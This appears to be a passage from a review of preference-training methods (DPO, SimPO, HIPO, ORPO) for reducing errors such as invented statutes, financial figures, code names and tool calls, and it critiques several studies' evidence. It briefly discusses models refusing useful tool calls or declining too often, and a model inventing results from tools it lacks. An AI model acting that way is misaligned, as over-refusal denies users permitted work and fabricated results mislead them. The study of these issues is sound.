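The paper argues that SimPO's length normalisation suppresses necessary detail, citing small drops in two word-overlap scores. This is possible, but the scores don't support it, because one of them, CIDEr, fell further with DPO (from 0.527 to 0.520) than with SimPO (to 0.524).

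### What expert review adds, and what it costs

Experts can judge which errors matter. A missed collapsed lung and a missed old rib fracture each count as one omission in a simple tally, but only the first is likely to be an emergency. *CRIMSON* (2026) notes that radiologists weigh some kinds of error more heavily than others, so a count of errors may not match their overall judgment. In its benchmark, three cardiothoracic radiologists rate two candidate reports for each of 100 cases.

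Hein and colleagues' models trained on BERTScore pairs scored higher on the findings score, but when a radiologist marked up 18 reports from three cases, the models trained on GREEN pairs seemed better. The radiologist also marked repeated sentences and references to earlier scans that the model was never given. Three hand-picked cases are too few to settle which scorer is better, but they do show that the findings score misses some faults.

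Expert preference does not directly measure factual errors. Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025), in *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, trained models to prefer each patient's real report to one from another patient chosen at random. A radiologist compared 100 reports from one of these models with the starting model's reports, preferring the trained model's in 33 cases and the starting model's in 7, with 60 ties. That is a convincing lead, but the radiologist judged completeness as well as quality. One report that the paper presents as more detailed describes both a "large" and a "small to moderate" collection of fluid around the same right lung, while the reference report mentions no such fluid.

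The two reviewers in the trial by Kim and colleagues were a doctor of rehabilitation medicine and a medical student. They agreed closely (a kappa of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they worked mainly by comparing outputs with the reference text. A radiologist might have noticed a true finding that the reference left out, or an error in the reference.

Small reviews can detect only large differences between models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of severe misreadings from 50% to 40%, a trial would need about 390 independent cases for each model. If two experts each spent five minutes on every reading, reviewing four models would take 260 hours of expert time. Giving every model the same cases reduces the number needed, because some images are hard for all of them.

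## Trials in law, finance, code and tool use

Many errors in law, finance and programming are easier to check than a misread X-ray. A program can look up a statute, search a source for a dollar amount or compare a line of code with the one a developer wrote. Even so, the results of preference training in these fields are mixed. It almost eliminated one kind of false tool call, but in code completion it barely improved on SFT, and one version made the model much worse. In finance, there is good evidence that SFT can cause numerical errors, but no trial has tested whether preference training removes them.

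### Law: training on the questions a model still gets wrong

HIPO, the method behind the highest legal score in the comparison of DPO and SimPO, concentrates training on hard questions. Hu and colleagues first ran SFT, then repeated the following loop three times:

1. The model answers the training questions.
2. A program extracts the statutes that each answer quotes and compares them with a database of real ones.
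3. The researchers drop a question if the answer quotes its statutes correctly and is close in meaning to the reference answer.
4. For the remaining questions, the reference answer becomes the chosen answer and the model's own becomes the rejected one.
5. The model trains on these pairs, and the result becomes the reference model for the next round.

(The paper's pseudocode has the opposite condition in step 3, apparently by mistake.) Replacing the reference model resets every DPO margin to zero.

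The loss adds an NLL term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HIPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-I(y_l)\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The factor *I*(*y<sub>l</sub>*) activates the term when the rejected answer misquotes statutes. The term encourages the model to quote provisions word for word, as lawyers want.

The table gives the share of quoted statutes that were correct in name, number and text.

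| Stage | GLM4 9B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| SFT | 26.9% | 24.2% |
| HIPO, round 1 | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| HIPO, round 2 | 33.9% | 25.8% |
| HIPO, round 3 | 38.4% | 27.4% |

On GLM4, the three rounds raised the score more than 11 points above SFT. On Qwen2 they added only three points, and the final model scored slightly below single-stage SimPO (28.5%). The evidence that HIPO outperforms simpler methods therefore comes from GLM4 alone.

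Selecting hard questions seems to be the most important part of HIPO. Without it, GLM4 did no better than with ordinary DPO, so the extra rounds and the NLL term brought no visible benefit on their own. The paper also reports a test without repeated rounds, but all five scores are identical to those of the SFT model, so the test can't show what repetition adds to a single round.

The chosen answers came from the SFT data and the rejected ones from the model. This kind of mismatch ruined accuracy in the experiments on short Chinese questions but not here, probably because SFT had already taught the models to write in the style of the chosen answers.

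The strict measure covers three of the five errors that Hu and colleagues define: a wrong law name, a wrong number and an invented provision. The other two, irrelevant provisions and advice that contradicts the law, fall under the relevance and truthfulness scores. The truthfulness score is lenient. It gives 6 out of 10 to advice that the reference statute neither supports nor contradicts, so a model can score fairly well with noncommittal advice.

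The trained GLM4 recited statutes far more accurately than much larger general models of the time, such as GPT-4o (16.0%) and Llama 3.1 405B (5.0%), although GPT-4o's advice scored higher for truthfulness. But a law firm does not need a model to recite statutes from memory if a search tool can put the text in the prompt. Hu and colleagues tested retrieval with three statutes per question, but they report only how closely the answers resembled the reference answers, not how many statutes were correct. The study therefore does not show whether the training works better than search.

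### Finance: when SFT teaches a model to invent figures

The clearest result in finance concerns the risks of SFT. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B with two fine-tuned versions of it. One was trained on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, and the other on those examples plus 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculations. All three models summarised the same 240 texts, a third of which were excerpts from real company filings.

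The researchers sorted unsupported claims into three levels by how hard they are to detect. The table gives the percentage of summaries that their automatic detector flagged.

| Level | Example | Before fine-tuning | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |
| 2. Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 3.3 | 34.6 | 45.8 |
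| 3. Claim without an amount | "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9 | 3.8 | 13.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives 98% instead of 90.8% for the last model.) Li and Liu conclude that fine-tuning made the model less reliable at every level, but the level 3 measurements show the reverse. They attribute the reversal to the detector, which flagged phrases such as "remained stable" even when the model had taken them from the source. That is plausible, but it means the level 3 figures can't support their conclusion.

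The level 1 detector also wrongly flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real filings that contained amounts. Manual inspection showed that the model had copied those amounts correctly. The most reliable evidence comes from the 120 texts that contained no absolute amounts, since any sum of money in their summaries must be invented. The original model invented a sum in 0.8% of these summaries, the model trained on financial writing in 96.7%, and the model with all three kinds of training in 90.0%.

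Li and Liu also conclude that training on calculations made the problem worse, but on these 120 texts the model with that training did slightly better than the one without it. The whole increase comes from the texts that did contain amounts, where the detector is less trustworthy. The stronger finding is that better arithmetic did not stop the model from inventing amounts. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of its test sums within 1% of the right answer, compared with none for the original model, but summarizing a text without amounts requires no arithmetic.

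The fine-tuned models had learned to follow a template. One source text stated that a company's data center revenue had grown by 142% and gave no amounts. The model trained on financial writing reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of its summaries, regardless of the source. SFT had apparently taught it to include such figures in financial summaries, much as SFT on doctors' summaries taught a clinical model to add doses that were not in the records.

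Preference pairs seem well suited to this error. The chosen summary would omit the amount, and the rejected one would be the fine-tuned model's own summary with an invented amount. Li and Liu suggest this kind of contrastive training but did not try it. SFT on examples that correctly omit amounts might also work and would be the obvious baseline.

The available trial of DPO in finance does not provide the missing evidence. In *Direct Preference Optimization Using Synthetic Data*, Pavlyshenko and Bulka trained Llama 3 8B on a public dataset of financial tasks, then ran DPO on 33,000 preference pairs for question answering. The chosen answers came from the dataset. GPT-4o produced the rejected answers by rewriting the chosen ones to leave out important information, add irrelevant material or change the tone.

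The pairs trained the model on completeness, focus and style, since none of these edits was meant to make an answer false. The only measure was a GPT-4 score from 1 to 5. On question answering, the original model scored 4.77, compared with 4.67 after SFT and 4.89 after DPO. These scores were all close to the maximum, and the paper gives no margin of error. DPO may have led to answers that GPT-4 scores higher, but the trial can't show whether they contained fewer financial errors.

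### Code: where SFT was enough

Training on rejected answers does not always help, and code completion is the main counterexample. An editor's autocomplete has to fill a gap between existing lines of code within a few hundred milliseconds, so developers use small models for it. These models often produce code that calls nonexistent methods or uses undefined variables.

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) collected about 400,000 such gaps from public code in eight programming languages. The developer's original code was the chosen completion. Three OpenAI models wrote plausible but wrong alternatives, each with one of four errors: an invented method, an invented parameter, an undefined variable or a fictitious import. The researchers selected about 100,000 of the resulting pairs.

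The researchers trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. SFT used only the chosen completions, while DPO and ORPO used both the chosen and rejected completions from the same pairs. The test contains 1,950 gaps to fill. The table gives the percentage of completions that exactly matched the developer's code, first in full and then after each completion was cut to the same number of lines as the developer's code.

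| Training | 3B, full | 3B, cut | 7B, full | 7B, cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.9 | 52.0 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| SFT | 58.7 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 16.9 | 24.2 | 25.8 |
| ORPO | 59.7 | 59.9 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

Exact match counts a valid line as wrong if it differs from the developer's, so it measures hallucination only indirectly. Even so, SFT greatly improved the scores, while DPO left both models scoring far worse than before training.

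Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to completions that continue past the end of the gap. They argue that DPO can favour any completion that differs from the rejected one, including one that is too long. A more specific reason may be that both completions in a pair normally stop at the same place, so the token that ends the answer appears in both. DPO raises that token's probability in one and lowers it in the other, and the two effects nearly cancel. SFT directly raises the probability of stopping, as does the supervised term in ORPO. The untrained models already tended to run on, and DPO did little to correct this.

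However, overrunning explains only a small part of the lost score. Cutting the extra lines raised the 7B model's score by only 1.6 points and left it 36 points behind SFT, although some completions may have had extra text on the last line, which this correction misses. Likelihood displacement could account for much of the rest. The two completions usually differed in a single name, and training on such similar pairs is most likely to make both answers less probable. The paper does not report the log-probabilities that would show whether this happened.

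The DPO runs may also have had poor settings. The project's records list four completed runs of DPO and ORPO, only enough to run each loss once on each model, so the settings were apparently not tuned. The paper gives neither β nor a separate learning rate for DPO. If DPO used SFT's rate of 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, it trained all the weights at five times the highest rate that Meng and colleagues tried. It also seems to have started from the original models, whereas developers usually run DPO after SFT. The result is good evidence that DPO can fail badly as a substitute for SFT, but it does not show how DPO would perform after SFT.

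ORPO is the better test of whether the wrong completions were useful, because it combines them with supervised training on the right ones. It gained little over SFT, scoring 1.0 point higher on the smaller model and 0.7 points higher on the larger, with one training run each. On eight other tests of code completion, ORPO stayed within two points of SFT on the 7B model. A well-tuned DPO run might have gained more from these pairs, since ORPO also added little in the trial on therapy replies, where DPO after SFT helped a good deal.

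The researchers attribute this result to selecting the training examples for difficulty, which meant that the chosen side carried most of the useful information. That explanation does not fit their main experiment, which applied no difficulty filter. A simpler explanation is that the surrounding code leaves few correct ways to fill a gap. When SFT makes the right name more probable, the wrong ones must become less probable, so a separate example of a wrong name adds little.

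SFT also needed a lot of data. The 7B model scored 18.7% after training on 5,000 examples and 26.9% after 20,000, both well below its score before training. It reached 61.7% with 50,000, and doubling the data brought no further gain. The smaller model improved with 20,000 examples, so the amount needed varies, but a team with a few thousand corrected completions can't assume that SFT will help.

SFT also had side effects. Most training completions were about one line long, and on a separate test of longer Python completions, the 3B model's score fell from 27.1% to 11.0%, while the 7B model's rose from 16.1% to 22.9%.

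### Tool use: stopping calls to tools that do not exist

A language model acting as an agent can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. It sometimes calls a tool it hasn't been given, and may then invent the result. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model of that name, describes a small DPO experiment aimed at reducing this error.

The researchers had the model, already trained with SFT, write 32 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. From these solutions they built about 50,000 on-policy pairs of three kinds. In the first two, only correctness determined which solution was chosen, and the model had tools in one kind but not the other. In the third, the model had no tools, and any solution that tried to call one was the rejected answer.

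Training lasted only 50 steps of 128 pairs, or 6,400 pairs at most. This may be why the researchers got similar results from a set of 10,000. The loss combined DPO with a supervised term at a weight of 0.2 and a small KL penalty. The table gives the results without tools on AIME25, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | False tool calls, before | False tool calls, after |
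|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME25 | 80.9% | 84.6% | 1.25% | 0% |
| GPQA | 65.2% | 69.2% | 8.33% | 0.7% |

On GPQA, false tool calls fell by more than 90% and accuracy rose by four points. Some of that rise may come from questions on which the model had previously tried to call a tool instead of solving the problem. The experiment did not compare DPO with more SFT on the correct solutions, so it can't show how much the rejected solutions contributed. The released model was trained without DPO because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable results.

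Reinforcement learning can also cause this error. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. They tested Qwen2.5 7B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving tasks with tools, and tried two remedies on the trained model. "No tools" means the model had none, and "wrong tool" means it had only an irrelevant one. The last column shows the average reward, which measures how well the model used tools when it had the right ones.

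| Model | False calls, no tools | False calls, wrong tool | Task reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

An explicit instruction not to use tools outside the supplied list made almost no difference. DPO helped much more, but the model lost about half of the skill it had gained from reinforcement learning, even though the training pairs covered both missing and available tools. When the tool was missing, the chosen answer said so and the rejected one contained a made-up result. When the tool was available, the chosen answer used it and the rejected one was a refusal.

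A single DPO experiment on one model, which had been making false calls in nearly every case, is too little evidence for Yin and colleagues' claim that this trade-off is unavoidable. *Nemotron 3 Nano* started with a much milder problem and used the model's own solutions, a supervised term and very few steps, any of which may have limited the damage. But its published DPO results cover only tests without tools, so they would not show whether DPO had made the model too reluctant to use tools when it had them.

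### Features that favour SFT or preference pairs

The most important factor in these trials was whether the model could already give the right answer. Before DPO, the NVIDIA model avoided false tool calls on more than 90% of the GPQA questions, so training only had to make that behaviour more consistent. By contrast, more than 90% of the statutes that the legal models quoted before SFT were wrong. Lowering the probability of an invented provision does not teach a model the real text, and most of the improvement came from SFT on answers that contained it.

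Suppressing guesses and adding knowledge are separate goals. Preference pairs can train a model to respond that it lacks a section number rather than guess one, which may be enough for a lawyer with access to a database. If the model must supply the number itself, the correct text has to come from supervised training or from a document in the prompt.

The choice between SFT and preference training also depends on how many answers are acceptable. A gap in a program may have only one sensible completion, which favours SFT. A financial report can be summarised well in many ways, and a single example shows only one of them. It doesn't show that different wording would be acceptable but an invented cash flow figure would not. A preference pair can isolate that error if one summary contains the invented figure and the two are otherwise comparable.

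Preference pairs also require an error that someone can label cheaply and correctly. A call to an undeclared tool is ideal, because a simple program can recognise it with certainty. Errors in amounts of money are nearly as easy to label when the source contains no amounts, but much harder when it contains several, as the mistakes made by Li and Liu's detector show. Labelling advice that subtly misapplies a statute may require paying a lawyer, and a team might get more from spending that money on correcting SFT answers or improving its search tool.

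Another reason to include some supervised training is that the model needs to stop in the right place. Running SFT first or adding an NLL term should reduce the risk of the model generating text past the end of the answer in any task with short answers, such as code completion, citations or database queries.

Models trained to decline when they lack the necessary information or tool should also be tested for declining too often. A model that always declined would pass every case where declining is correct, so the tests should also include cases the model can complete. A financial model should be tested on reports with and without amounts, a legal model on questions that the supplied statutes do and do not answer, and an agent on tasks with and without the right tool.
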